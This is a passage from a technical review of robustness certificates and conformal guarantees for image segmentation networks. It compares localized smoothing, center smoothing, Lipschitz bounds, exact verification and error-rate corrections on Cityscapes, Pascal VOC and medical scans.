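Schuchardt and colleagues tested the linear program on photographs from Pascal VOC, a segmentation benchmark, using a network called U-Net and noise levels from 0.15 to 1.0. Counting the localized certificates separately gave no guarantees beyond a radius of 0.45, while the linear program extended them to 1.15.

Whether localized smoothing beats ordinary smoothing depends on how one counts the noisy copies. With 10,240 copies per pixel for both methods, SegCertify at σ = 0.1 had an mIoU of 0.46 and an average certified radius of 0.24, while one localized version had an mIoU six points higher and a radius of 0.25. But the localized version needed separate copies for each of its 15 cells, 153,600 in total. When SegCertify also used 153,600 copies, it was better over most of the range, and localized smoothing kept an advantage only among some of the more accurate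 models.

The Cityscapes results were worse. Schuchardt and colleagues halved the height and width of the images and divided each into 24 cells, with 6,400 copies per cell, again making 153,600 copies in total. Producing them took 1,204 seconds per image on an NVIDIA A100, while solving a linear program took under three seconds. Localized smoothing gave stronger certificates than SegCertify only for models with an mIoU below 0.11, which are too inaccurate to be useful. Even with 153,600 copies for every cell, this limit rose only to 0.21.

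They suggest three possible reasons: they had not trained the networks on localized noise, distance on the grid may be a poor guide to what the network relies on, and the architecture, DeepLabV3, is designed to gather information from a wide area. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

The program also treats the shares pᵢ as known, although they are estimated from votes. If the estimate for one pixel is too high, the bound on the whole mask can be wrong. Localized smoothing therefore needs a correction for multiple testing, as SegCertify does, but the correction adds fewer copies than the grid does. At α = 0.01, by the formula for unanimous votes, a 512 × 1024-pixel mask needs 3.9 times as many copies as a single label. The grid multiplies the number by 24. If the total is fixed instead, dividing 153,600 copies among 24 cells lowers the largest share that a unanimous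 vote can prove. Under uniform noise, this would reduce the largest radius from about 3.7σ to 2.8σ.

The correction that Schuchardt and colleagues applied in these experiments is also too lenient. They used Holm's levels, which become easier to meet from one pixel to the next. This is safe in SegCertify because the threshold is fixed in advance, and pixels whose true shares exceed it cannot produce an error. Schuchardt and colleagues instead use the votes to compute the highest lower bound they can justify on each pixel's share, and any of these bounds can be too high. With two pixels of clearly different stability, the first bound can fail with probability α/2 and the second with probability α, for a total of up to 1.5α.

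For 524,288 pixels, the significance levels add up to about 13.7α. Most of this comes from the least stable pixels, which would usually abstain. If the least stable 5% abstain, the levels of the rest add up to 3α, or 0.03 instead of the stated 0.01. Bonferroni's correction, which was used for localized smoothing on graphs, would restore the guarantee.

### One distance for the whole mask

Center smoothing avoids separate tests by treating each mask as a single point. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, motivate it with the uncertainty that accumulates over individual certificates. The user chooses a distance between outputs, such as the share of pixels at which two masks differ. The method guarantees that the smoothed output moves by no more than a calculated distance under any perturbation of length ε:

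1. Run the network on a batch of noisy copies and choose the output with the smallest median distance to the others. This is the centre, and the method returns it as the prediction.
2. Check on a fresh batch that a ball around the centre holds close to half of the outputs. If not, abstain on the whole input.
3. Run the network on a third batch and find a distance r that contains a large enough share of the outputs. For ε = σ, this share is about 87%.
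4. Certify that the centre moves by at most 3r.

The 87% comes from the same formula as the radius of a single label. If 87% of the outputs lie within r of the centre, more than half still do after any perturbation of length σ. The new centre has its own ball containing about half of the outputs. Small safety margins in the procedure ensure that the two balls share an output, so the distance between the centres is at most the sum of the two radii. With the best possible centre, this bound would be 2r. It is 3r because the procedure chooses the centre from the sampled outputs, which can double the radius of the second ball.

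The calculation does not depend on the number of outputs. Kumar and Goldstein allow a 0.005 probability of error in finding the centre and another 0.005 in measuring r, so the union bound has two terms instead of two million. Their default sample sizes are still large, with 10,000 copies in each of the first two batches and a million in the third, which would take about six days for a full Cityscapes image at half a second per pass. For a face detector, they used 5,000 copies and then 10,000.

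Ambiguous pixels still affect center smoothing's guarantee. Suppose that under noise, 5% of the pixels in a mask are each equally likely to get either of two labels, independently of one another, and the rest never change. Two noisy masks then differ at about 2.5% of all pixels, so center smoothing certifies that at most about 7.5% can change. SegCertify would abstain on the 5% and certify each of the other pixels individually.

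The guarantee also does not limit where the changes occur. If at most 3% of a Cityscapes mask can change, about 63,000 pixels can still change, enough to erase a 250 × 250 square. When Schuchardt and colleagues calculated certified accuracy for center smoothing, they therefore had to assume that all the changes fall on correctly labelled pixels. Under this assumption, a mask that is 90% correct and can change by 7.5% has a certified accuracy of 82.5%.

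Kumar and Goldstein tested their method on face detection, image generation and image reconstruction, but not on segmentation. Schuchardt and colleagues compared it with SegCertify and localized smoothing on Pascal VOC, using a U-Net modified to label each quarter of the image separately. Both gave better combinations of mIoU and certified radius than Kumar and Goldstein's method.

Center smoothing suits outputs for which a single distance measures what the user cares about. For the face detector, Kumar and Goldstein obtained an easily interpreted guarantee that the box overlaps the original by at least 80% for perturbations up to a length of 0.5.

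### Lipschitz certificates

Massena and colleagues obtain a collective certificate from a single pass through the network. Their method does not use sampling, so it does not need the union bound.

Their networks have a known Lipschitz constant L, so a perturbation δ to the image changes the logits for all classes and pixels, taken together as one vector, by at most L‖δ‖. Each layer has a limit on how much it can increase the length of a change, and the linear layers cannot increase it at all. Multiplying these limits gives a limit for the whole network.

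The radius of a pixel depends on its margin M, the gap between its highest and second-highest logits. The cheapest way to close the gap is to lower the highest logit by M/2 and raise the runner-up by M/2. This is a change of length M/√2, so the image has to change by at least

R = M/(√2 L).

With L = 1, a margin of 0.28 gives a radius of about 0.2.

These radii give a stronger guarantee than the same radii from SegCertify because L limits the combined change of all the logits. Each pixel has its own logits, so the squared changes add up. To change a set of pixels, the attacker needs a budget of at least the square root of the sum of their squared radii. Finding the largest set that fits the budget is a knapsack problem, which means packing as much value as possible into a bag with limited capacity. The general problem is hard, but here all pixels have the same value, so the attacker does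 best by choosing the pixels with the smallest radii. The method only has to sort the radii and add their squares, smallest first, until the total exceeds the squared budget.

Take four pixels with radii 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4:

| Pixels to change | Sum of squared radii | Minimum budget, one shared perturbation | Minimum budget, separate counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
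| 3 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With a budget of 0.25, whose square is 0.0625, an attacker can change at most two pixels. Counting each pixel separately gives a bound of three, because three pixels have radii below 0.25.

The difference can be much larger for a full mask. If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 0.17 could change at most 289 (17²) pixels, but counting each pixel separately would certify none of the mask.

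### Accuracy and speed

Massena and colleagues calculated the lowest pixel accuracy that any perturbation within the budget could cause on 1024 × 1024 Cityscapes images. For SegCertify, they counted pixels that were both certified and correct.

| Radius | Method | Certified accuracy | Passes | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 81.8% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 53.5% | 60 | 59.8 |
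| 0.10 | SegCertify | 83.1% | 80 | 62.1 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 77.3% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 38.9% | 60 | 60.3 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.8% | 120 | 63.3 |

The Lipschitz network was about 600 times faster than SegCertify. With enough passes, SegCertify was more accurate, by one point at the smaller radius and seven at the larger. The passes take only a small part of SegCertify's runtime, about six seconds for 120 passes. Using a lookup table for the p-values might reduce the Lipschitz network's speed advantage to a factor of about 60.

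A further experiment applied both methods to the same Lipschitz network, using 128 × 128 photographs of pets. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to outperform the Lipschitz certificate. SegCertify's advantage on Cityscapes therefore probably comes largely from the more accurate network it can use.

Certified accuracy can be high overall even when small classes are poorly protected. On Cityscapes, the intersection over union for people was 0.47 without an attack. The guaranteed value fell to 0.32 at a budget of 0.01 and to 0.04 at 0.1, where overall accuracy was still certified at 81.8%. People cover few pixels, and an attacker can use the whole budget on them.

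Massena and colleagues also tested a network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel. They could guarantee only that it would miss, on average, at most 61% of polyp pixels at a budget of 0.1 and at most 87% at 0.3. Guarantees this weak would be little use to a surgeon, although real attacks may do less damage than they allow.

### The price of a built-in limit

Limiting how fast a network's output can change with its input also limits what the network can learn. Massena and colleagues trained two versions of DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes. The ordinary one reached 94.4% accuracy and an mIoU of 0.65, while the Lipschitz one reached 92.1% and 0.52. They had trained this Lipschitz network for accuracy, and its margins were too small to certify much. The networks in the certification experiments had larger margins but were even less accurate.

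With batches of 30 images, training a Lipschitz network took 2.4 times as long as training an ordinary one, but with batches of 100 it took only 9% longer. Lipschitz networks also cannot use standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, because those layers have no Lipschitz constant. Massena and colleagues therefore used a convolutional network, and they note that work on Lipschitz attention layers is recent.

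The certificate is pessimistic because it assumes that an attacker can produce any change in the logits of length up to Lε and direct all of it at the weakest pixels. Many such changes do not correspond to any perturbation of the image. Changing one region might also alter thousands of logits the attacker is not targeting, using up part of the Lε limit. The constant L also has to cover every image and every direction, even if the network is much less sensitive around the image in question.

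Attacks give a rough idea of how loose the bound is. Massena and colleagues ran three attacks designed for segmentation on 500 pet images and kept the most damaging result for each image. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack grew with the perturbation budget. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures, so part of the gap may be due to weak attacks.

### Why exact verification still handles only small networks

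An exact verifier could avoid both the sampling error of smoothing and the loose bound from a global Lipschitz constant by working out what the network does for every allowed input, but the number of cases is an obstacle. Most segmentation networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If the allowed perturbations can push a unit's input to either side of zero, the unit is called unstable, and the verifier may have to check both cases. With k unstable units, that means up to 2ᵏ combinations.

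Tumlin and colleagues attribute the failure of exact analysis on some large networks to this exponential growth, and write that high-dimensional segmentation "defeats exact verification". The problem appears even in very small networks. They tested 40 cases from ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units each. The exact method in NNV settled 23 cases and hit the 15-minute limit on each of the other 17.

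A segmentation network has far more units because its layers keep the layout of the image. A single layer with 64 channels at half the resolution of a Cityscapes image has 33.6 million units. If only one in 100,000 were unstable, the layer would have about 336 unstable units and up to 10¹⁰¹ combinations of their states.

Verifiers can avoid listing the cases by enclosing the possible values of each layer in a larger, simpler set. This is much faster, but the excess can build up from layer to layer until the final set contains several possible labels for a pixel and the result is "unknown". On the same 40 cases, NNV's approximate method took less than a second on average and left 15 undecided. The strongest tools start with approximate bounds and split a unit into its two cases only where the bounds are too loose, which delays the exponential growth but does not remove it.

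*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes neural network verification as an open problem. The competition's rules also favour small problems, because all the cases in a benchmark may take at most six hours in total and the largest graphics card available has 24 gigabytes of memory. If a benchmark treated every pixel of one Cityscapes mask as a separate case, each case would have about 10 milliseconds.

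Proving each pixel separately could also overstate how many pixels a single perturbation can change, because different pixels may fail under different perturbations. To get the exact number, a verifier would have to search for the perturbation that changes the most pixels across the whole mask, which is harder than checking one label.

Even a deterministic proof usually concerns an idealised network. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their numbers, so results very close to a decision boundary can depend on the software running the network. A mask with two million pixels is likely to have a few with margins that small. A cautious user could treat any pixel whose margin is within the possible rounding error as uncertified.

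## What is gained by allowing some pixels to be wrong?

The family-wise error rate counts a mask with one false certificate as a failure, the same as a mask with two million. That is strict for a street scene, where one false certificate in the sky would rarely matter. Weaker standards tolerate some errors and so need less evidence for each pixel. Two of them, k-FWER and the false discovery rate, apply directly to smoothing certificates. Conformal risk control also tolerates errors, but it concerns correct labels on new images, not resistance to attack.

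### Allowing a number of false certificates

The k-FWER is the probability of k or more false certificates in an image. If a method keeps it at or below α, then fewer than k certificates are false with probability at least 1 − α. Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary family-wise error rate.

The counting argument behind the union bound needs only a small change. Let K again be the number of false certificates. In every run with K ≥ k, the ratio K/k is at least 1, so

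P(K ≥ k) ≤ E[K]/k.

Testing each of the N pixels at level kα/N keeps the expected number of wrong pixels, E[K], at or below kα. By Markov's inequality, the probability of k or more wrong pixels is then at most α, however the pixels depend on one another.

If k is a fixed share of the mask, each pixel's level doesn't depend on the number of pixels N. With k = N/1000, that level is α/1000. At α = 0.001 and τ = 0.75, 49 unanimous votes are then enough, while guaranteeing no false certificates requires 75 for a Cityscapes image and more for a larger one. However, the number of permitted errors grows with the image, reaching 2,096 for Cityscapes.

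Fischer and colleagues suggest this standard for users who can accept a small proportion of errors. In an appendix, they test a procedure by Lehmann and Romano that relaxes the levels as pixels pass, much as Holm's does. They used artificial components that were labelled correctly 95% of the time, except for one that was less stable. With a million components, allowing a single error gave a "huge gain" in the share certified, and allowing errors in 0.1% or 1% of components also increased that share greatly.

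It is surprising that one error in a million should matter, since allowing it only doubles the level for each test. The likely reason is that vote counts are whole numbers. With 100 copies, α = 0.001 and τ = 0.75, the procedure would give these results:

| False certificates allowed | Votes needed | Components certified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 12% |
| 1 | 97 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 93 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 89 | 99.6% |

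Doubling the level happens to be just enough for components with 97 votes to pass. If one error were allowed on a Cityscapes image, 97 votes would be enough once 55% of the pixels had passed, instead of 77% under Holm's correction. This would make no difference for an image where most pixels are stable.

### Allowing a share of false certificates

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false certificates among those issued, with the share counted as zero if none are issued. It limits the proportion of errors, although Fischer and colleagues describe it as a limit on their expected number. A rate of 0.1% allows an average of about 1,900 false certificates if a method always certifies 90% of a Cityscapes image, but only one if it always certifies 1,000 pixels.

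Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard procedure in 1995. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with the level iq/N, where q is the target rate. It then finds the last p-value at or below its level and certifies that pixel and all those before it, including any whose p-values were above their own levels. The level rises with i because a longer list of certificates can contain more false ones without exceeding the same share.

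The five p-values used earlier to illustrate Holm's correction were 0.001, 0.012, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.040. With q = 0.05, the levels are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The largest p-value, 0.040, is below its level of 0.05, so the procedure certifies all five pixels. Holm's correction certified three of them, and Bonferroni's certified one.

Unlike those corrections, this procedure needs an assumption about how the tests depend on each other. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or, as Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2001, if they are positively dependent in a particular way. Roughly, a high vote count at an unstable pixel must not make high counts at other pixels less likely. A segmentation mask could easily violate this at a border. If noise moves the predicted edge of a kerb towards the road, pixels on the road side lose votes for "road" while pixels on the pavement side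 gain votes for "pavement".

Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that works under any dependence. It divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is about 15.1 for a Cityscapes image. The table compares the standards for such an image, with α and q equal to 0.001 and τ = 0.75. The false discovery rate rows apply when the method certifies 90% of the pixels. The last column gives the chance that a pixel with a true share of 0.95 passes with 100 copies.

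| Guarantee | Level per pixel | Minimum copies | Votes needed out of 100 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false certificates | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 75 | 98 | 12% |
| Fewer than 2,097 false certificates | 10⁻⁶ | 49 | 94 | 77% |
| False discovery rate, any dependence | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 34 | 91 | 97% |
| False discovery rate, positive dependence | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 25 | 89 | 99.6% |
| Each pixel separately | 0.001 | 25 | 89 | 99.6% |

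When most pixels are stable, controlling the false discovery rate removes nearly all the penalty for a large output. It helps most when there are few copies.

The false discovery rate is also an average over runs. A rate of 0.001 allows every certificate to be false in one run in 1,000, while the k-FWER limits how often such a run can occur. The rate for a whole image also may not hold in part of it. If 0.1% of a mask's certificates are false, they could include every certificate on a pedestrian. A guarantee of no false certificates covers every region at once, including one that the user picks after seeing the mask.

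Fischer and colleagues did not pursue control of the false discovery rate because they felt that it left certified robustness for "a more relaxed probabilistic setting". Anani and colleagues still controlled the family-wise error rate in 2024, and no certified segmentation method appears to have adopted the false discovery rate since. The closest use may be a conformal method for medical images mentioned in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026). That method limits the false discovery rate when a network outlines separate objects, but its guarantee concerns whether predictions are correct, not whether they withstand attacks.

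### Allowing an average loss per image

Conformal risk control measures how wrong an output is, not just whether it is wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate it with a network that estimates, for each pixel of a bowel image, the probability that it belongs to a polyp. A lower cut-off for marking a pixel catches more of the polyp but also marks more healthy tissue. The loss for an image is the share of polyp pixels missed, and the method chooses a cut-off that keeps the expected loss at or below a target ε.

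Let λ be a setting that marks more pixels as it increases, and let Lⱼ(λ) be the loss on calibration image j. The loss must never rise as λ increases, and it must have a known maximum B, which is 1 for a share. With m calibration images, the rule given in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) amounts to choosing the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_m(λ) + B)/(m + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra B stands in for the unknown loss on the new image. If that loss were known, the user could choose the smallest λ that brings the average loss over all m + 1 images to at most ε. By exchangeability, the new image's expected loss at that λ would also be at most ε. Assuming the worst possible loss, B, gives the same λ or a larger one, and a larger λ cannot increase the loss, so the bound still holds.

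The method needs at least B/ε − 1 calibration images, because B/(m + 1) alone must not exceed ε. When the loss is a share of pixels, B = 1, so ε = 0.05 requires at least 19 images. This minimum doesn't depend on the images' resolution, because each image contributes one loss.

The guarantee covers new images that are exchangeable with the calibration images. Attacked images are not exchangeable with them, so an attacker who altered every image after calibration could push the average loss far above ε. Ordinary changes of setting can also weaken the guarantee. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* calibrates a separate acceptance threshold for each class in street scenes, and reports that error control weakened when the dataset changed.

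### What the calibrated masks look like

The minimum number of images can give a valid mask that is too large to use. With the 20 images that Gaillochet and colleagues used, the rule at ε = 0.05 allows an average calibration loss of only 0.25%, because the extra B takes up almost all of the 5%. On pancreas scans, the standard method's mask contained 99.8% of the pancreas but was 140 times as large as the network's original mask.

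At ε = 0.1, the standard region was still 51 times as large as the original. Gaillochet and colleagues reduced this to 4.3 times by first averaging each pixel's probability with those of pixels that a pretrained vision model represents similarly. The two regions contained 94% and 92% of the pancreas. More calibration images also help. On heart ultrasound, increasing the number from 20 to 100 lowered the share of the target covered from 95.4% to 92.4%, closer to the required 90%, and improved the overlap with the true outline. Gaillochet and colleagues tuned their method on the same images they used for calibration, which the theorem does not strictly allow, but coverage stayed close to the required level or above it.

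Very low error targets can make the method mark everything it is allowed to. *Adaptive Computation with Conformal Certification* (2026) uses risk control to choose which parts of a tumour scan to process in more detail. For one network, targets of 1% and 2% led it to select every part it could. A better network can meet the same target while marking less, so *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) includes the calibration step in training. On polyp images, this reduced the false-positive rate by 23% to 42% on average.

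Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, shrink the predicted mask instead of enlarging it. They limit the false-positive pixels that remain to a chosen share of the original mask, with a probability of at least 90% for a new image. This is a limit on how often an image fails, not on an average loss. With 250 calibration images of polyps, they compared raising the network's cut-off with erosion, which repeatedly strips pixels from the edge of the mask:

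| False positives allowed | Images within the limit, no calibration | Images within the limit, higher cut-off | Mask kept, higher cut-off | Images within the limit, erosion | Mask kept, erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 93% | 70% | 90% | 58% |
| 1% | 17% | 93% | 53% | 90% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 91% | 47% | 91% | 11% |

A mask that meets the limit can still be completely wrong. In one of Mossina and Friedrich's failure cases, every remaining pixel was a false positive. The limit permits this because it measures false positives as a share of the original mask. If a mask shrinks from 10,000 pixels to 100 and all 100 are wrong, the false positives still make up only 1% of the original. They avoid dividing by the size of the smaller mask because the resulting share could rise as the mask shrinks, which would break the calibration.

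Shrinking or enlarging a mask also cannot correct a network that has merged two objects into one. Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation*, therefore return several alternative masks for the object at a chosen pixel. They run the network with many settings and find the smallest group of settings that includes a good mask for enough of the calibration objects. They then remove near-duplicates and recalculate how much overlap they can promise. The guarantee is that at least one mask overlaps the true object by a stated amount, measured as intersection over union:

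| Objects | Overlap promised | Target | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm fields | 0.696 | 80% | 79.7% |
| Cells | 0.760 | 80% | 83.5% |
| Vehicles | 0.842 | 90% | 84.3% |

The best single setting did worse, reaching 66% for fields and vehicles and 80% for cells at overlaps of 0.70 to 0.80. Most sets contained three masks or fewer, but the user does not know which mask is good.

The shortfall for vehicles may be due to chance. With 105 calibration and 121 test pixels, the result would vary with a standard deviation of about four percentage points even if all the pixels were independent. Lu and colleagues also chose the targets after looking at the calibration results, and their main guarantee is exact only as the calibration set grows without limit. They provide another version that splits the calibration data and uses conformal risk control to give a guarantee for finite samples.

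### Could the allowed errors cover a whole object?

A method can have a small average loss and still miss a small object entirely. Suppose a scan contains 10,000 tumour pixels, 9,500 in one tumour and 500 in another. A mask that marks all of the first tumour and none of the second has a loss of 5%, so it meets a target of ε = 0.05. The target applies only to the average loss across scans, so a method could also meet it by missing every tumour in one scan out of 20 and nothing in the rest.

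Networks do make this kind of mistake. *Lesion Overlap Ranks PET Segmentation Models* (2026) compared five networks on PET scans, which show how strongly tissue absorbs a radioactive tracer. All five missed many of the same small, faint lesions, which often added little to the total tumour volume. But a lesion's volume is a poor guide to its importance. *Spatial Atlas-Informed Loss Ensembles for Whole-Body PSMA PET/CT Metastasis Segmentation* (2026) notes that missing a tumour in the liver can change a patient's treatment in cases where missing a small one in a lymph node would not.

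Paul and colleagues measured how a single target distributes errors across an image. Their method leaves the predicted mask unchanged and marks pixels for a person to check, aiming to leave at most 20% of the wrong pixels unmarked on average. Most wrong pixels lie along the predicted outline, so a single threshold can meet this target while neglecting errors elsewhere. They therefore calibrated one threshold for pixels within five pixels of the outline and another for the rest:

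| Images | Thresholds | All errors left unmarked | Errors far from the outline left unmarked | Image marked for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | One | 18.1% | 31.8% | 9.8% |
| Skin | Two | 19.0% | 19.3% | 11.4% |
| Breast ultrasound | One | 17.9% | 36.4% | 15.1% |
| Breast ultrasound | Two | 18.8% | 20.9% | 20.0% |

The distant errors fell to about the target, but this required more checking. Flagging an equally large area of the highest-risk pixels did not have the same effect, because the risk scores tended to be highest along the outline. The 20.9% is slightly above the target, but the test had only 52 ultrasound images with distant errors, and the guarantee limits the average over many calibrations. The guarantee also assumes that the images are independent, which Paul and colleagues could not verify for the ultrasound set because it has no patient identifiers.

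Applying the skin thresholds to images from another collection raised the share of distant errors left unmarked to 26.2%. Recalibrating on 100 images from that collection lowered it to an average of 19.3%.

Limiting the unmarked errors in each image requires marking much more area than limiting the average. Paul and colleagues also calibrated thresholds so that, in each region, the chance of leaving more than 20% of an image's errors unmarked was at most 5%. A union bound over the two regions limits the chance of failure in either to 10%. The marked area roughly doubled, to 24% of a skin image and 39% of an ultrasound image, but little of that increase comes from the union bound, which has only two terms.

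An object-level loss addresses the problem more directly by counting missed objects instead of missed pixels. *Conformal Segmentation in Industrial Surface Defect Detection with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) describes earlier work on object detection that calibrated the proportion of objects missed. In the example with two tumours, this loss would be 50% instead of 5%. The loss still lies between 0 and 1, so the minimum number of calibration images is unchanged.

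Paul and colleagues tried a similar loss on the skin images, counting connected groups of at least 25 wrong pixels and treating a group as found if the method marked at least a tenth of it. Adding the resulting warnings to the regional ones raised the share of missed lesion areas that the method found from 82% to 90%, and the marked area from 11.4% to 12.9%. The share found depends heavily on the threshold, and when they required half of each area to be marked, regional warnings alone found only 54%.

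Smoothing certificates could protect important objects in a similar way. Suppose the network labels 2,000 pixels of a Cityscapes image as people in the first batch of noisy copies. A method could allot half of α to guaranteeing no false certificates among those pixels and the other half to guaranteeing fewer than 2,097 elsewhere. With 100 copies, both tests would require 95 votes, whereas guaranteeing no false certificates anywhere in the image would require 98. The split would not protect a person whom the network labels as road in the first batch, because those pixels would fall under the weaker guarantee.

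Conformal methods also depend on what the network detects. In one of Paul and colleagues' ultrasound images, the network missed a small lesion entirely and the risk scores barely responded to it. The regional method marked part of the lesion, and the single threshold marked none. Paul and colleagues also cite a study of PET scans in which a single threshold could meet a target for missed tumour volume but not for missed lesions. If the network gives no sign of a lesion, a lower threshold can find it only by also marking much of the healthy tissue.
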